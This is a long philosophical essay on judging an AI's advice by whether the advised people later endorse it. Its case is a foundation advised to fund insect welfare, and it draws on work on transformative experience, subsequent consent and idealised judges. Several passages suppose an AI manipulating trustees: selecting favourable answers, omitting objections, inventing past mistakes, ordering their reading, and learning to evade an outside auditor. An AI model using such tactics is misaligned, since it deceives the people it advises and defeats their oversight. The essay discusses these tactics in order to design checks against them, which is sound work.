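Premise 3 looks easier to resist. A person who loves one of the outcomes is arguably too partial to compare it fairly with the others. The principle would then survive, because it wouldn't apply to the teenager. But it also wouldn't apply to advisees who had grown attached to what the advice brought them, so this defence does little to help someone who wants to score advice by endorsement.

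Premise 5 is hard to deny in the teenager's case. It is more controversial in Harman's other main case, in which parents decide against a cochlear implant for their deaf baby and later love the deaf adult their child has become. She assumes that it is worse to be deaf than to hear, and many deaf people disagree.

Another possible diagnosis is that the teenager would be glad either way, since if she waited she would love the child she had later. Harman agrees that this shows something is wrong with the reasoning, but thinks it doesn't explain what. People who would be glad either way often conclude that both choices are reasonable, and here one of them isn't. Comparing how glad each choice would make someone doesn't help either. Harman imagines Mary, who can barely support her four children. A fifth would leave the whole family worse off, but Mary would be passionately glad to have had the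 child, and only mildly glad to have been prudent if she hadn't.

The reasoning works for the paper because the value of the work explains both why Harman should do it and why she will be glad she did. The teenager's gladness comes from a love that would arise whether or not she had chosen well. So approval is evidence for a choice to the extent that the choice's merits help produce the approval. Harman thinks they usually do, so expecting to be glad of a choice is a reason to think it is right, though other facts can defeat that reason. Her examples include misleading evidence, love or attachment, and being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become.

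The foundation, however, asks whether the advice was right, and the answer is a belief rather than a preference. Harman allows that the principle might be true for beliefs even though it is false for desires, because beliefs always aim at the truth, which doesn't change when people form attachments. Her argument therefore counts mainly against asking "Are you glad you moved the money?" A trustee who has grown fond of the insect programme's staff could truthfully answer yes to that question and no to "Was the advice right?" The foundation could ask both. If hardly anyone gave different answers to the two questions, an auditor might suspect that attachment was influencing the judgments.

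This protection is weaker if the right weight for insects is whatever the trustees would endorse under the right conditions. A trustee's belief about the weight would then be partly a belief about what they themselves would care about on reflection, so advice that changed those concerns could also change which weight is right.

### When every convert approves

In *Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of *Transformative Experience*, L. A. Paul (2014) imagines a more extreme change. You have one chance to become a vampire, painlessly and permanently. All your friends have already done it, and they tell you that life now has a meaning it never had before, but that they can't explain it to a human. Even a vegetarian Buddhist neighbour, who was bitten against her will, says she loves her new life (quoted in Paul Bloom's *Arguing with the Vampire*, 2019). Paul argues that it would be suspect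 to rely on your friends' word alone, because they now have the preferences of vampires.

Vampires may have learned something that humans cannot know, or, as Paul (2019) suggests in *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, the bite may have twisted their desires. Either would make every vampire recommend being bitten. If the bite makes people approve of it whether or not it improves their lives, their approval is no evidence that it does, no matter how many vampires approve.

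Bloom presents the dispute as a conversation in a bar and gives the vampire most of the good arguments. The vampire points out that a change of preference is not suspicious in itself, since someone who dislikes jazz can sensibly take a course that will make them love it. She adds that people are bad at predicting what will make them happy, so they should pay more attention to those who have already had an experience, especially when they can't imagine it for themselves.

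But the human makes an exception for morality. He thinks it is wrong to treat people as food and expects that he would stop thinking so after the bite. If he is confident that his moral view is correct, he has no reason to want to lose it. The trustees are also taking moral advice, so the exception seems to cover them. But if it were applied strictly, no one could ever welcome a moral correction, including the one about hummingbirds. It is more plausible as a warning against experiences known to change people's moral views whether or not the new views are better.

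The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes religious and ideological conversions as possible real cases of such experiences. It notes that when two outlooks differ too much, people who hold one can no longer take up the other, even if they once held it. A trustee in that position can't really compare the two views, however sincere the verdict. The foundation could check for this by asking each trustee to state the case for the old policy well enough to satisfy someone who still supports it. It should also notice if a trustee insists that nobody can understand without spending a year funding work on beetles, because that gives an outsider nothing to assess, and almost all the considerations about insects can be put into words.

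### Comparing the other choice

Dana Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, considers people who make such choices for someone else, especially parents. The journalist A. J. Liebling reported that an old clown from the Fratellini family explained on French television why there were so few good young clowns. When he was a child, his father, "bless him", had broken his legs so that he would walk comically, but people now disapproved of such things. If later endorsement were enough to justify a choice, it would justify the father's.

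Howard thinks the mistake is to consider only one option. The father should also have asked what his son would say if his legs were left alone. The son would probably have been glad of that too, and his gladness would have been easier to trust. The clown's approval may be what the philosopher Jon Elster called an adaptive preference, which people form without noticing because their other options are gone. The father couldn't tell in advance whether his son would truly value his life as a clown or only make the best of it.

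Howard thinks a person's later gladness supports a choice if that person would also have regretted the alternative and both attitudes would be reasonable. The table applies this comparison to four of the cases Howard discusses. Milo, the hero of the children's book *The Phantom Tollbooth*, wants to be out of school when he is in it and in school when he is out.

| Choice | Attitude if it is made | Attitude if it is not made | What the comparison supports |
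|---|---|---|---|
| Working on the paper | Glad | Regretful | Working |
| Forgoing a deaf child's implant | Glad | Glad | Neither option |
| Sending Milo to school | Regretful | Regretful | Neither option |
| Breaking the boy's legs | Glad, perhaps adaptively | Glad | Leaving his legs alone |

Howard is therefore stricter than Harman, who counts expected gladness as a reason unless something defeats it. Howard counts it as a reason only after someone has looked at the alternative. When one person chooses for another, Howard uses the comparison only to decide whether the choice is a permissible way to treat the other person, which is a lower standard than whether it is the best choice.

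An auditor could apply this to the trustees by finding a similar board whose AI advised it to leave the money with hens. If that board is just as content after a year, the first board's contentment is little evidence about insects. This is the same comparison as in the two-sided experiment, but it uses people who have lived with a decision rather than people who have heard an argument.

Advice to a foundation also affects who later judges that advice. Ten years after an AI advises a foundation to fund insect work, most of the board may be people who joined because of that work. They would sincerely endorse the advice, even if the AI had changed none of their minds. The foundation would get a fairer verdict if it also asked the trustees who had left.

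### Consent that comes afterwards

Philosophers had a similar argument about paternalism, interfering with people for their own good. Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism* (1972), proposed that parents' power over their children is limited by what the children will later come to welcome. He called this future-oriented consent and compared it to a bet that the child will one day see that the parents were right. Rosemary Carter (1977), in *Justifying Paternalism*, extended the idea into a general consent-based theory. According to Van De Veer (1979), in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*, Carter accepted both explicit consent after the event and a disposition to consent when asked or when given some relevant information.

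The obvious objection is that an intervention can produce the approval that is supposed to justify it. In *A Theory of Justice*, John Rawls considered a case, retold by Howard, in which a psychiatrist uses a treatment such as electric shocks to make a patient give up one philosophical belief for another. The patient may always approve of the treatment afterward, but Rawls thought this had no bearing on whether it was justified. Justifying the treatment by the patient's later approval would be circular, because the treatment causes that approval.

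Howard thinks Rawls dismissed the patient's approval too quickly. The approval is worthless if the treatment simply implanted it. But the patient might instead have developed new values over the following years and be able to defend them with reasons that don't mention the treatment. Those values have a cause, as everyone's do. Parents who insist on piano lessons, for example, are also trying to raise someone who will approve of the lessons.

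Eric Chwang's *A Defense of Subsequent Consent* (2009) distinguishes cases of later consent by how the consent was caused. Brainwashing bypasses a person's reasoning, whereas a pedestrian pulled back from an unsafe bridge can still decide for himself whether he minds. Chwang points out that consent given in advance is equally worthless if it comes from brainwashing, so the problem is the brainwashing rather than the timing. If brainwashing reversed an earlier opinion, we can rely on the earlier one. But children who grow up in a cult never had an earlier opinion, so in their case we need to know which ways of forming an opinion are legitimate, a question Chwang leaves open.

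A rule against bypassing people's reasoning would not prohibit the most worrying kind of AI influence. The AI that always picked the most favourable of four honest answers influenced the trustees entirely through their reasoning.

Chwang also separates consent from gladness. Suppose a prankster throws your bag into a river, and neither of you knew that a poisonous scorpion had just crawled into it. You can be glad of the prank and still demand payment for your belongings. For Chwang, consenting afterwards means no longer minding, in the sense of giving up any claim to complain. Even if the trustees' consent were valid by this standard, it would show only that they have no grievance against the AI, which could be true even if its advice was wrong.

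### What psychiatric patients said later

Psychiatrists have tried asking people afterwards. In *Mental Health and Law* (1975), the psychiatrist Alan Stone defended involuntary treatment partly on the ground that patients would be grateful for it once they recovered, an argument that became known as the thank-you theory.

William Gardner and colleagues (1999), in *Patients' Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization*, interviewed 433 American patients soon after they entered a psychiatric hospital, some voluntarily and some not. The researchers interviewed 267 of them again four to eight weeks after discharge. Of those who had originally said they didn't need to be in hospital, 52% now said they had needed it, while only 5% of the others changed their minds the other way. But patients who had felt coerced still felt that way, and they didn't seem grateful even when they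 had come to agree that they needed treatment.

Agreement was lower in a study that followed up after a year, *Patients' Views and Readmissions 1 Year After Involuntary Hospitalisation* (2009), by Stefan Priebe and colleagues. Of 1,570 involuntary patients in England, the researchers interviewed half in the first week and about half of those again a year later. At that point 40% thought their admission had been justified. Because only about a quarter of the patients gave final answers, the share among all 1,570 could in principle have been anywhere from 10% to 85%. Patients who hated the hospital may well have been the least willing to talk to researchers, though people who had recovered and moved on would also be hard to find.

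The patients who were more satisfied with their treatment in the first week were more likely to consider the admission justified a year later. Priebe and colleagues (2010) put a similar question to patients in 11 European countries. After three months, the share who thought their admission had been right ranged from 46% to 86% across countries. Some countries may make better decisions about whom to admit, but kinder staff or a stronger habit of agreeing with doctors could also raise the figure.

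These figures don't show how many admissions were right. Some patients may see a danger they had missed, now that their delusions have lifted. Others may have learned that staff treat disagreement as a symptom and that patients who agree go home sooner. Either would produce the lopsided change that Gardner and colleagues found. Disagreement is equally ambiguous, since some patients who still object may still be ill. The studies also lack Howard's comparison, because nobody knows what the same patients would have said if the hospital had sent them home.

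Psychiatrists can check some of the facts behind an admission, such as whether the patient had stopped eating or whether the neighbours really were plotting. The trustees can't check how much weight an insect's suffering deserves, but they can examine how they came to change their minds.

### Explaining the earlier mistake

The philosopher Charles Taylor argued in *Explanation and Practical Reason* (1993) that people can often show that one view is better than another without proving either from scratch, by showing that moving to it from the other view reduced error. The move might have removed a contradiction, cleared up a confusion, or brought in something relevant that the earlier view ignored. In one example, Joe isn't sure whether he loves Anne, because he also resents her and has vaguely assumed that nobody can do both. When he realises that people can, he sees that he does love her.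 His new view explains why he used to be unsure, but his old view can't explain the new one as a mistake, and he could return to it only by becoming confused again.

The trustee who gave up the argument from size made a change of this kind. The new view explains the old mistake, which was to apply a standard to beetles that the trustee had never applied to birds. To return to the old view, the trustee would have to forget about the hummingbird. Another trustee might instead be persuaded after months of reading vivid descriptions of wounded beetles. That trustee might call their old view callous, but a former ally on the board could just as well call the new one sentimental. Each view can explain the other as an error, so the change gives no reason to prefer the later one.

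Taylor's standard is comparative, so meeting it shows only that the trustees now hold a better view than before. Even after they stop treating size as a reason, a beetle might deserve a hundredth of a hen's moral weight or a millionth. There is also more than one way to resolve a contradiction, and the trustee could have stopped caring about hummingbirds instead. An AI that chose which contradictions to point out, and which solution to suggest for each, could lead the trustees through a series of real improvements to a conclusion it had picked in advance.

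An AI could also invent the mistake. Cults tell their converts that they used to be blind, and the victim of the paperclip advertisement might say that he had never properly appreciated paperclips. An AI could easily tell the trustees that they had neglected insects only out of disgust. This would sound plausible because people do find insects disgusting, even if disgust had nothing to do with the old policy.

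The foundation can make this kind of faking harder by counting something as an earlier mistake only if it violated standards the trustees had written down before the advice arrived. It can also have someone argue that the change of mind was itself the mistake, and that it happened because the trustees heard thirty well-chosen answers and nobody equally able replied to them. If that account is as credible as the trustees' own, the later view loses its advantage. The person making the argument has to be about as capable as the AI, though, or their failure to find a good one would prove very little.

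### Learning where the view came from

The philosopher John Christman bases his account of autonomy on whether people would accept how they came to hold an attitude. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), he proposed that a desire is a person's own if they did not resist its development while paying attention to it, or would not have resisted if they had paid attention. Their reflection must also be minimally rational, free of self-deception, and free of influences that inhibit it. In *The Politics of Persons* (2009), he revised the test so that an attitude passes if a person who reflected on it in light of its history would not feel alienated from it or want to disown it.

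The foundation could run a version of this by showing each trustee the full record at the end of the year, including the conversations with the AI, the other answers it could have given, and any pattern in the ones it chose. The trustee would then answer the original question again. The one who changed their mind about size would probably keep their new view, since the point about hummingbirds is just as good whoever made it and for whatever reason. A trustee who learned that the AI had information that spared insects might starve, but never mentioned it, might feel used. The users who regretted sending messages a chatbot wrote for them, and said "It wasn't me", reacted in much the same way.

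Christman's test is about autonomy, so passing it is only indirect evidence that a belief is correct. People can be fully at peace with how they came to hold a false belief, or reject a true one because they are embarrassed about where they got it. A trustee who found out that the AI had used flattery might abandon its conclusion, even though the AI had also given a sound argument for it.

A persuasive AI could pass this test falsely if it wrote the history itself. The foundation can prevent this by using the original logs and having an outsider explain them. An AI that changes what the trustees find acceptable is harder to guard against. A cult member who learns exactly how the recruiters worked may call their methods merciful. A man whom a marketer manipulated into loving paperclips may thank the marketer, because ten seconds of manipulation now seems minor compared with what he discovered.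 When a new outlook includes approval of the way it spreads, more information about its origin won't make people disown it. Christman's conditions are meant to exclude influences that inhibit reflection, but somebody has to decide which influences do that, and by the end of the year the trustees may be poor judges of it.

Before the advice arrives, the trustees could instead list the kinds of influence they would accept, such as new evidence and counterexamples, and the kinds they would not, such as flattery or the omission of a known objection. An outsider would later compare the logs with the list. The trustees would thus judge the methods before the AI could affect their opinion of them.

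Even a crude check could help. Suppose *m*, the share of people the AI wins over, is 0.5. The outsider catches half of the endorsements that the AI's influence produced, at the same rate for right and wrong advice, and the foundation stops counting them. This has the same effect as halving *m*, so the likelihood ratio of an endorsement rises from 1.38 to 1.79. The gain would shrink if developers trained the AI on the endorsements that survived the check, because the AI would then learn to influence people in ways the outsider doesn't catch.

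## How idealised must the conditions of endorsement be?

A trustee who hears the critics, reads the logs and writes down their own standards in advance will probably judge the insect advice better than one who does none of this. The better-prepared trustee may still reason badly about tiny probabilities, know little about beetles and be in a hurry to finish. The foundation could improve the conditions further, but each improvement makes the verdict harder to obtain.

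### Four possible judges

The easiest judge to consult is the actual trustee a month later. By then the trustee's original mood has mostly passed, but their ignorance, loyalties and habits of thought remain. The foundation only has to ask for the trustee's verdict and assume that the answer is honest.

The foundation could also give the same trustee the biologist's evidence, the critics' best papers and a week away from other work, and promise to keep the answer anonymous. This corrects mistakes about known facts and removes fatigue and fear of colleagues. The verdict is still observable, but it takes more time and effort to obtain. It also depends on the organisers' judgment about which papers to include and which pressures matter, and they can't remove a bias that nobody has noticed.

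A group could do more. Suppose thirty people with different starting views study insect suffering for ten years, with secure salaries, their own researchers, and protection from lobbyists and persuasive AIs. They could catch each other's errors, test a principle on hundreds of cases, and change their minds without embarrassment. But this would give us the group's verdict on only one question. To score other advice, a scorer would have to extrapolate from shorter panels, assuming that opinions that shifted during a month would have kept shifting the same way. The scorer would also have to assume that the members agreed because of the arguments and not because they had spent a decade together.

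The last judge is a version of the trustee who knows every relevant fact, imagines each one vividly and never reasons badly. No such person will ever exist, so a scorer has to estimate the verdict. That requires a theory of which facts are relevant and what perfect reasoning is. The scorer then has to work out what this trustee would care about after changing more than any human ever has.

A better judge helps only if the scorer can find out what the judge would say. Suppose the advice is either right or wrong, the judge would assess it correctly with probability *q*, and the scorer identifies the judge's verdict correctly with probability *e*. If the two kinds of error are independent, the scorer reaches the right answer with probability

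*qe* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *e*).

The second term covers cases where the judge is wrong and the scorer misidentifies the verdict, so the two mistakes cancel out. The table uses invented figures.

| Judge | Judge is right (*q*) | Scorer identifies the verdict (*e*) | Scorer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual trustee, a month later | 65% | 100% | 65% |
| Same trustee, better informed and free of known pressures | 75% | 95% | 72.5% |
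| Group after ten protected years | 85% | 75% | 67.5% |
| Fully informed, perfectly rational trustee | 100% | 60% | 60% |

With other figures, another row would come out best. But if the scorer can only guess what the perfect judge would say, *e* is 50%, and the scorer is right half the time no matter how good the judge is.

### Where the perfect judge comes from

Philosophers invented the perfect judge to help define what is good in terms of what people want, not to score advice. They needed it because people sometimes want the wrong thing. Shemmer (2011) retraces this reasoning in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, starting with the simplest theory, that something is good for a person if the person desires it. But people can desire a strong drug without knowing what it will do to them, so the theory has to refer to what they would desire if they knew the consequences.

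The people endorsing the advice also need to know the alternatives and be able to understand what they are told. They may need to have experienced the options, because a description of something, such as a film, doesn't tell people how it will affect them. And they must be rational enough to connect what they have learned with their other desires.

By now the informed person may have little in common with the actual one. Shemmer imagines a labourer with little education whose informed self has learned mathematics and loves proving theorems. The informed self would enjoy spending an evening on a hard theorem, but the labourer would be miserable. To avoid this kind of problem, the philosopher Peter Railton proposed in 1986 to treat the informed self as an adviser, so that a person's good is what their informed self would want the actual person to want, given the actual person's situation.

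Other philosophers have used similar idealised people for different purposes. Roderick Firth proposed in 1952 that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows all the non-moral facts, imagines them vividly, and is impartial, calm, consistent and otherwise normal. Richard Brandt, in 1979, counted a desire as rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the available facts, a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that people have reason to do what their fully rational selves would want them to do, and that all fully rational people would converge on the same answers.

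In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky turned the idea into a goal for a powerful AI and named the goal coherent extrapolated volition. The AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. It would act where these extrapolated wishes agree. The writer Gwern, in *Against utilitarianism*, notes how similar this is to the philosophers' theories, so objections to those theories may also apply to Yudkowsky's proposal.

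These theories have different implications for the insect advice. Railton's adviser tells people what is good for them, not what is morally right, and a trustee's own life might go better if they never thought about insects. Firth's observer addresses the moral question and gives every foundation the same answer. Smith's theory also gives every foundation the same answer, but only if fully rational people would converge. If humanity's extrapolated wishes about insects stayed divided, Yudkowsky's AI would have no instruction to follow.

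### Could anyone know that much?

In the mid-1990s Connie Rosati and David Sobel argued that the idea of a fully informed person is incoherent. In Shemmer's summary of their objection, a fully informed judge can compare several lives properly only by knowing how each one feels to the person living it. The judge would have to occupy all of those points of view at once, but some of them exclude one another.

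Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, explains why comparing ways of life is harder than comparing ice cream flavours. Eating liquorice ice cream leaves a person's other tastes unchanged, but choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of resolute obtuseness means choosing which sensibilities to develop. A normal person can fully appreciate only one of these lives. Someone who could appreciate both would be so changeable that they might have no settled personality on which to base a preference.

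Having the experiences one after another doesn't solve the problem, because earlier ones change later ones. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) recalls his example of comparing all the first kisses a person might have had. After the first few, the judge can no longer experience one as a first kiss. The judge could instead forget each life before starting the next, as Gwern's outline of Sobel's 1994 paper describes. But this produces separate verdicts, each formed within a different life, and someone has to decide how to combine them when they disagree.

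The insect question is an extreme case. A fully informed judge would have to know what it is like, if it is like anything, to be a wounded beetle, and compare that with being a caged hen. A human mind probably couldn't have a beetle's experience without adding human thoughts to it, and a mind that could would have little in common with the trustee.

Gwern replies that the objection requires a judge who never makes a mistake. People applying any moral theory can meet a case they can't work out, so requiring infallibility would count against every theory. If the judge may sometimes be wrong, imperfect ways of comparing lives are acceptable. Commenters on the same essay add that some comparisons are easy, such as comparing a day spent reading a good book with a day of being beaten up by baboons. A definition can also leave some cases undecided, as the definition of "bald" does.

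Norlin replies that Rosati's arguments work against theories in which a person knows everything about the options, but not against theories in which people know as much as they are capable of knowing. Fumagalli (2025) takes a similar position in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*. He distinguishes the preferences people actually have, those they can form with accurate information and careful judgment, and those they would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities. He defends the second as a basis for welfare and calls theories based on the third untenable.

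The better-informed trustee on the scale is close to what Fumagalli has in mind and, unlike the perfect judge, could actually be asked for an endorsement. But because information comes in degrees, someone has to decide how much is enough. Fumagalli accepts that this may vary with the people involved and the choices they face. For the insect advice, a reasonable minimum might be knowing the evidence on insect pain, the known side effects of sparing insects from pesticides, and the best objection to multiplying small chances by enormous numbers.

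Even a coherent perfect judge might have no authority over the trustee. Rosati argued that a person's good must connect with what the person cares about. Norlin gives the example of a blunt person who hurts their friends. An ideal adviser must empathise with the friends to understand the hurt, but a person who lacks empathy may not care what such an adviser wants. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that people's motivations include their ideals about what kind of person to be. A trustee who wishes they cared more consistently about animals would then have a reason of their own to listen to the adviser, but one who is content to find insects ridiculous might not.

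Shemmer adds the case of an informed self who undergoes a religious conversion that the evidence permits but doesn't require. The convert wants the actual person to convert too, though converting would be unreasonable from that person's standpoint. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent doesn't help to define well-being, because benevolence means wanting what is good for someone, which already assumes an account of well-being. Shemmer suggests that the adviser must be able to justify the advice, at least in principle, to somebody whom the actual person has good reason to trust. The foundation could apply this by requiring an AI that tells the trustees their ideal selves would endorse the insect grants to give reasons that a biologist or critic they trust can follow and assess.

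### Why improve the judge at all?

David Enoch raised a more basic problem in *Why Idealize?* (2005). People charge a watch's battery because they want the watch to track the time, which doesn't depend on it. If the time were whatever the watch showed, any reading would be correct, and they would have no such reason to charge the battery. Likewise, improving the judge makes sense if there is an independent truth to track. Someone who thinks endorsement itself makes advice right seems to have no comparable reason to prefer an informed endorsement to an ignorant one.

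Sobel doubts that full information is possible, but he thinks there is a reason to idealise. He compares idealisation to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The tester cleans the person's palate between flavours, varies the order and makes sure the person is equally hungry each time. These steps ensure that the person is reacting to the ice cream and not to something else, such as the taste of toothpaste, and they don't assume that one flavour is really the best. Likewise, a desire based on a false picture of something is in a sense not a desire for that thing. Enoch was not persuaded, and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

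Sobel's reply gives the foundation a good reason to show trustees what the pesticide does to insects, whichever view of correctness they hold. It gives less support to other usual idealised conditions, such as impartiality, or calm in someone who already understands the facts. These conditions change how a person responds to the facts, so a believer in endorsement needs another reason to prefer the calm response.

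Enoch's watch example also suggests how much idealisation is enough if there is an independent truth. To catch a train, people only need to fix the faults in a watch that would make them late. Similarly, a foundation that believes in an independent truth about insects can correct the faults it knows about in the conditions of endorsement, and stop when the next correction isn't worth the effort. If endorsement makes the advice right, stopping early is riskier, because changing the conditions may change which advice is right.

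Even the simple requirement that the judge know the facts is hard to specify. David Velleman objected to Brandt in 1988 that the same facts can be represented in different ways, and that people's desires may depend on which representation they encounter. A trustee might see insect deaths presented as a number, a graph or a film of one beetle dying, and each could move the trustee by a different amount. Showing the trustee all three wouldn't be neutral either, since the trustee would still see them in some order and give each some share of attention.

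Some philosophers chose differently between two disaster programmes depending on how the options were worded. A perfect judge would give the same answer under both wordings, but consistency alone doesn't determine whether the judge should choose the safe programme or the gamble.

### Two perfect judges who disagree

Suppose a trustee will read everything relevant to insect suffering, in one of two orders. In the first, the trustee begins with studies of wounded beetles, starts to care about the beetles, and later treats the paradoxes about tiny probabilities as puzzles to solve. In the second, the trustee begins with the paradoxes, learns to distrust any argument that multiplies a small chance by an enormous number, and later sees the case for helping beetles as another such argument. Both versions of the trustee learn the same facts and make no logical errors, but they disagree about the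 grants.

More information may not settle what the trustee would endorse. The trustee can learn what follows from a principle, but must still decide whether to give up the principle or the intuition that conflicts with it. If more information doesn't settle that choice, and endorsement is what makes advice right, the scorer has no single ideal verdict to estimate.

The differences may disappear with enough reflection. The foundation could look for early signs of this by giving several panels the same material in different orders. If the panels' average ratings are 30 points apart after a week and 5 points apart after a year, the order probably has only a temporary effect. If the gap stays at 30, the panels give no reason to expect convergence. Even a shrinking gap could mislead, since panels that talk to the same AI may converge on its opinion.

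The scorer can also accept some disagreement. Suppose a trustee has 20 equally idealised versions. All of them would give insects some weight if insects feel pain, and none would spend the whole budget on soil mites, but 11 would move a tenth of the budget and 9 would not. Any one of them is a good enough guide for rejecting the soil mite plan, but not for deciding whether to move the tenth. A cautious scorer would count advice as right if nearly all the versions would endorse it, count it as wrong if nearly all would reject it, and leave the rest unscored. The unscored advice is likely to include much of what the trustees most wanted help with.

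Path dependence also means that an AI could choose which ideal self the trustee becomes by choosing the order of the trustee's reading. If both orders count as equally good reflection, an auditor would find no mistake in the process and no better verdict to compare the result with. The auditor could object only that the AI made the choice instead of the trustee.

### Asking an AI to set the conditions

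The trustees might well ask the AI whether the judge should be calm, as Firth thought, or feel something of the beetle's pain, and whether consistency should override a strong intuition, since these are philosophical questions. Suppose it recommends that the judges spend a week watching injured insects at close range, because vivid acquaintance with the facts is part of good reflection. Brandt's theory gives this advice some support, but the week would probably also raise the share of judges who endorse the AI's original advice. To find out whether the second piece of advice was right, the foundation would need another panel, and someone would have to set the conditions for that panel as well.

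The trustees could rely on their present views about good reflection, but those views may be mistaken. A trustee who now values consistency above everything else might reconsider on discovering that it would require giving up a cherished belief. The trustees could instead ask which conditions their ideal selves would choose, but they can't identify those selves without first choosing the conditions. It is little reassurance if the people a process produces approve of it, since cult recruits also approve of the process that converted them.

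Some stopping points are better than others, although one can always ask why the group should have ten years and not a hundred. People who disagree about insects, and even about the nature of ethics, can agree that a judge should not be exhausted, deceived or paid for a particular answer. This agreement justifies most of the differences between the better-informed trustee and the actual trustee a month later, but people agree much less about what a perfect judge would be like.

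Where people disagree about which conditions are best, the foundation can test whether the choice matters. It could ask one panel to judge calmly from written evidence and another to judge after a week with the insects. If both endorse the advice, the foundation doesn't have to decide which panel was in the better state of mind. If they differ, it should report both results and treat the advice as unsettled.

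The AI that gave the advice should not choose the panels' conditions. A different AI would have less to gain from the choice, but if developers build later AIs on its views about good reflection, a poor assumption in those views could persist in the later AIs.

### A chain of near-future judges

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano and colleagues suggest that people could approach better judgment through many small steps, assessing each step for themselves. This proposal doesn't require anyone to describe the perfect judge.

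In their version, an AI considers many possible futures, and a person chooses which of their possible selves a day from now should make the next choice. If one has eaten and another has missed a meal because of something the AI did, the person will probably choose the one who has eaten. That self chooses a successor in the same way, and the process continues for a long time. The AI then picks the action it predicts the last person in the series would like best. At any step, people may instead choose somebody else, or a machine, that they consider wiser.

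The foundation could do something similar in real time, in yearly steps. In 2028 the trustees would judge whether things are on course to go well in 2029. They might ask whether the board will still hear from serious critics, whether members can disagree without losing their seats, and whether the AI will be writing the minutes. In 2029 they would ask the same about 2030, and so on, so nobody in 2028 would have to decide whether the board of 2048 will be wise.

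Each of these judgments is easier than the one it replaces. The trustees of 2028 share nearly all their concepts with the trustees of 2029. A theory of suffering from 2048 would baffle them if they met it all at once, but the board will encounter it gradually, and by 2040 its members may have argued about most of it. The question is also easier, because a trustee who doesn't know how much a beetle matters morally can often tell whether a colleague still listens to objections.

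The AI's task is easier too. In Christiano and colleagues' account, it has to keep people safe and preserve their options until they work out what they want. They don't expect it to predict in any detail what people in the distant future will think. People living fairly ordinary lives should also be easier to predict than an imaginary person who has thought for ten thousand years.

The proposal makes some large assumptions: that people can stay safe while they take their time, that they will accept AIs doing only the basics in the meantime, and that both the people and the AI reason reasonably well. Christiano and colleagues say it is not at all clear whether the process leads somewhere good. They argue in its defence that life without AI already works this way, since people's choices today affect who will be choosing tomorrow. They compare both the process and life without AI to a bucket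 brigade, a line of people who pass water by hand to a fire.

Small errors could still add up. Suppose a board on the right track has a 95% chance of staying on it each year. If failures are independent and nobody repairs them, the chance that the board is still on track after 20 years is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Ten two-year steps with a reliability of 90.25% each would give the same 36%, so shorter steps help only if they make each judgment so much easier that the board makes fewer errors per year.

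The result also depends on the failures being independent. Suppose that nine boards in ten never go wrong, and each of the rest has a 50% chance of going wrong each year. The average reliability in the first year is again 95%, but after 20 years 90% of the boards have still not gone wrong. The other 10% almost certainly have, and their members may have no way of knowing which kind of board they belong to.

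Repair makes a bigger difference. Let *r* be the chance each year that a board that is off track gets back on track. If *p* is the chance that a board is on track this year, the chance that it is on track next year is 0.95*p* + *r*(1 − *p*). For a board that starts on track, this gives the following results.

| Chance of repair each year (*r*) | On track after 20 years | Level in the long run |
|---|---|---|
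| 0 | 36% | 0% |
| 5% | 56% | 50% |
| 10% | 68% | 67% |
| 20% | 80% | 80% |
| 50% | 91% | 91% |

The chance of being on track falls towards zero as the chain grows unless mistakes are repaired, in which case it settles at *r*/(*r* + 0.05). Over a century, a board that notices one mistake in five each year does better than one that makes half as many mistakes but never notices any.

This calculation assumes that a board can recover from any mistake, but the worst mistakes change the judges so that they no longer recognise them as mistakes. As Christiano and colleagues point out, people looking a day ahead can tell that they will have eaten and that nobody will have shot them, but may miss that a clever manipulator will have talked to them. Suppose a fifth of all failures are permanent in this way, and boards recover from the others at a rate of 20% a year. The chance of being on track is then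 about 70% after 20 years and 36% after 100. Recovery delays the fall to 36% by 80 years, but the permanent failures still add up.

The foundation should therefore take particular care over changes that would be hard to undo. Each board could list what it would worry to see its successors do, and the successors could read the list before they judge the next year. Former trustees could keep the right to object. One- or two-year grants would let a later board change course. If a board instead endows a permanent institute for soil mites in 2031, its successors will have much less money to correct the mistake.

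## How long can the wait be, and can the verdict be predicted instead?

Nobody has yet given the trustees a good reason to wait a year rather than a month or a decade. A longer wait makes a verdict better in some ways and worse in others, so some length should be best, and that length should depend on what the foundation or the developer wants the verdict for. If the best wait is too long for them, they might have a model predict the verdict instead.

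### What a longer wait gains and loses

A longer wait mainly helps by exposing the trustees to more objections. No critic has seen the AI's advice on the day it is given. A month later, a trustee may have heard that insects spared from a pesticide can starve, and later someone may have pointed out that the same argument favours soil mites over everything else. First impressions also have time to fade. In Hackenburg and colleagues' ten-month follow-up, most of the effect of a single AI conversation had faded.

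A longer wait also leaves more time for things unrelated to whether the advice was right to change the verdict, such as a documentary about bees, a new chair or a bad year for the foundation's investments. The trustees' values may drift, and some trustees will leave. Fewer than half of Hackenburg and colleagues' participants answered the follow-up, and people who come back may not be typical. The developer may also have replaced the AI, in which case the verdict is about an adviser that nobody consults any more. By contrast, a foundation can usually still hire the same human consultant five years later.

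### A model of the best lag

Suppose every objection that would matter to the trustees has the same chance of reaching them in any given month. Most will then arrive early, and the share that has arrived after a lag of *L* months is 1 − exp(−*L*/τ), where τ is the time by which 63% have arrived. Suppose also that the verdict loses relevance at a constant rate, so that exp(−*L*/σ) of it remains after *L* months, and σ is the time by which it has fallen to 37%. The value of the verdict is the product of the two:

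*V*(*L*) = (1 − exp(−*L*/τ)) × exp(−*L*/σ)

The value rises at first, because objections arrive quickly, and falls later, when few are left to find. Setting the derivative to zero gives the lag at which it peaks:

*L*\* = τ ln(1 + σ/τ)

The table uses a τ of six months.

| σ (months) | Best lag (months) | Information gathered | Relevance left | Value at the best lag | Value after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
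| 3 | 2.4 | 33% | 44% | 0.15 | 0.02 |
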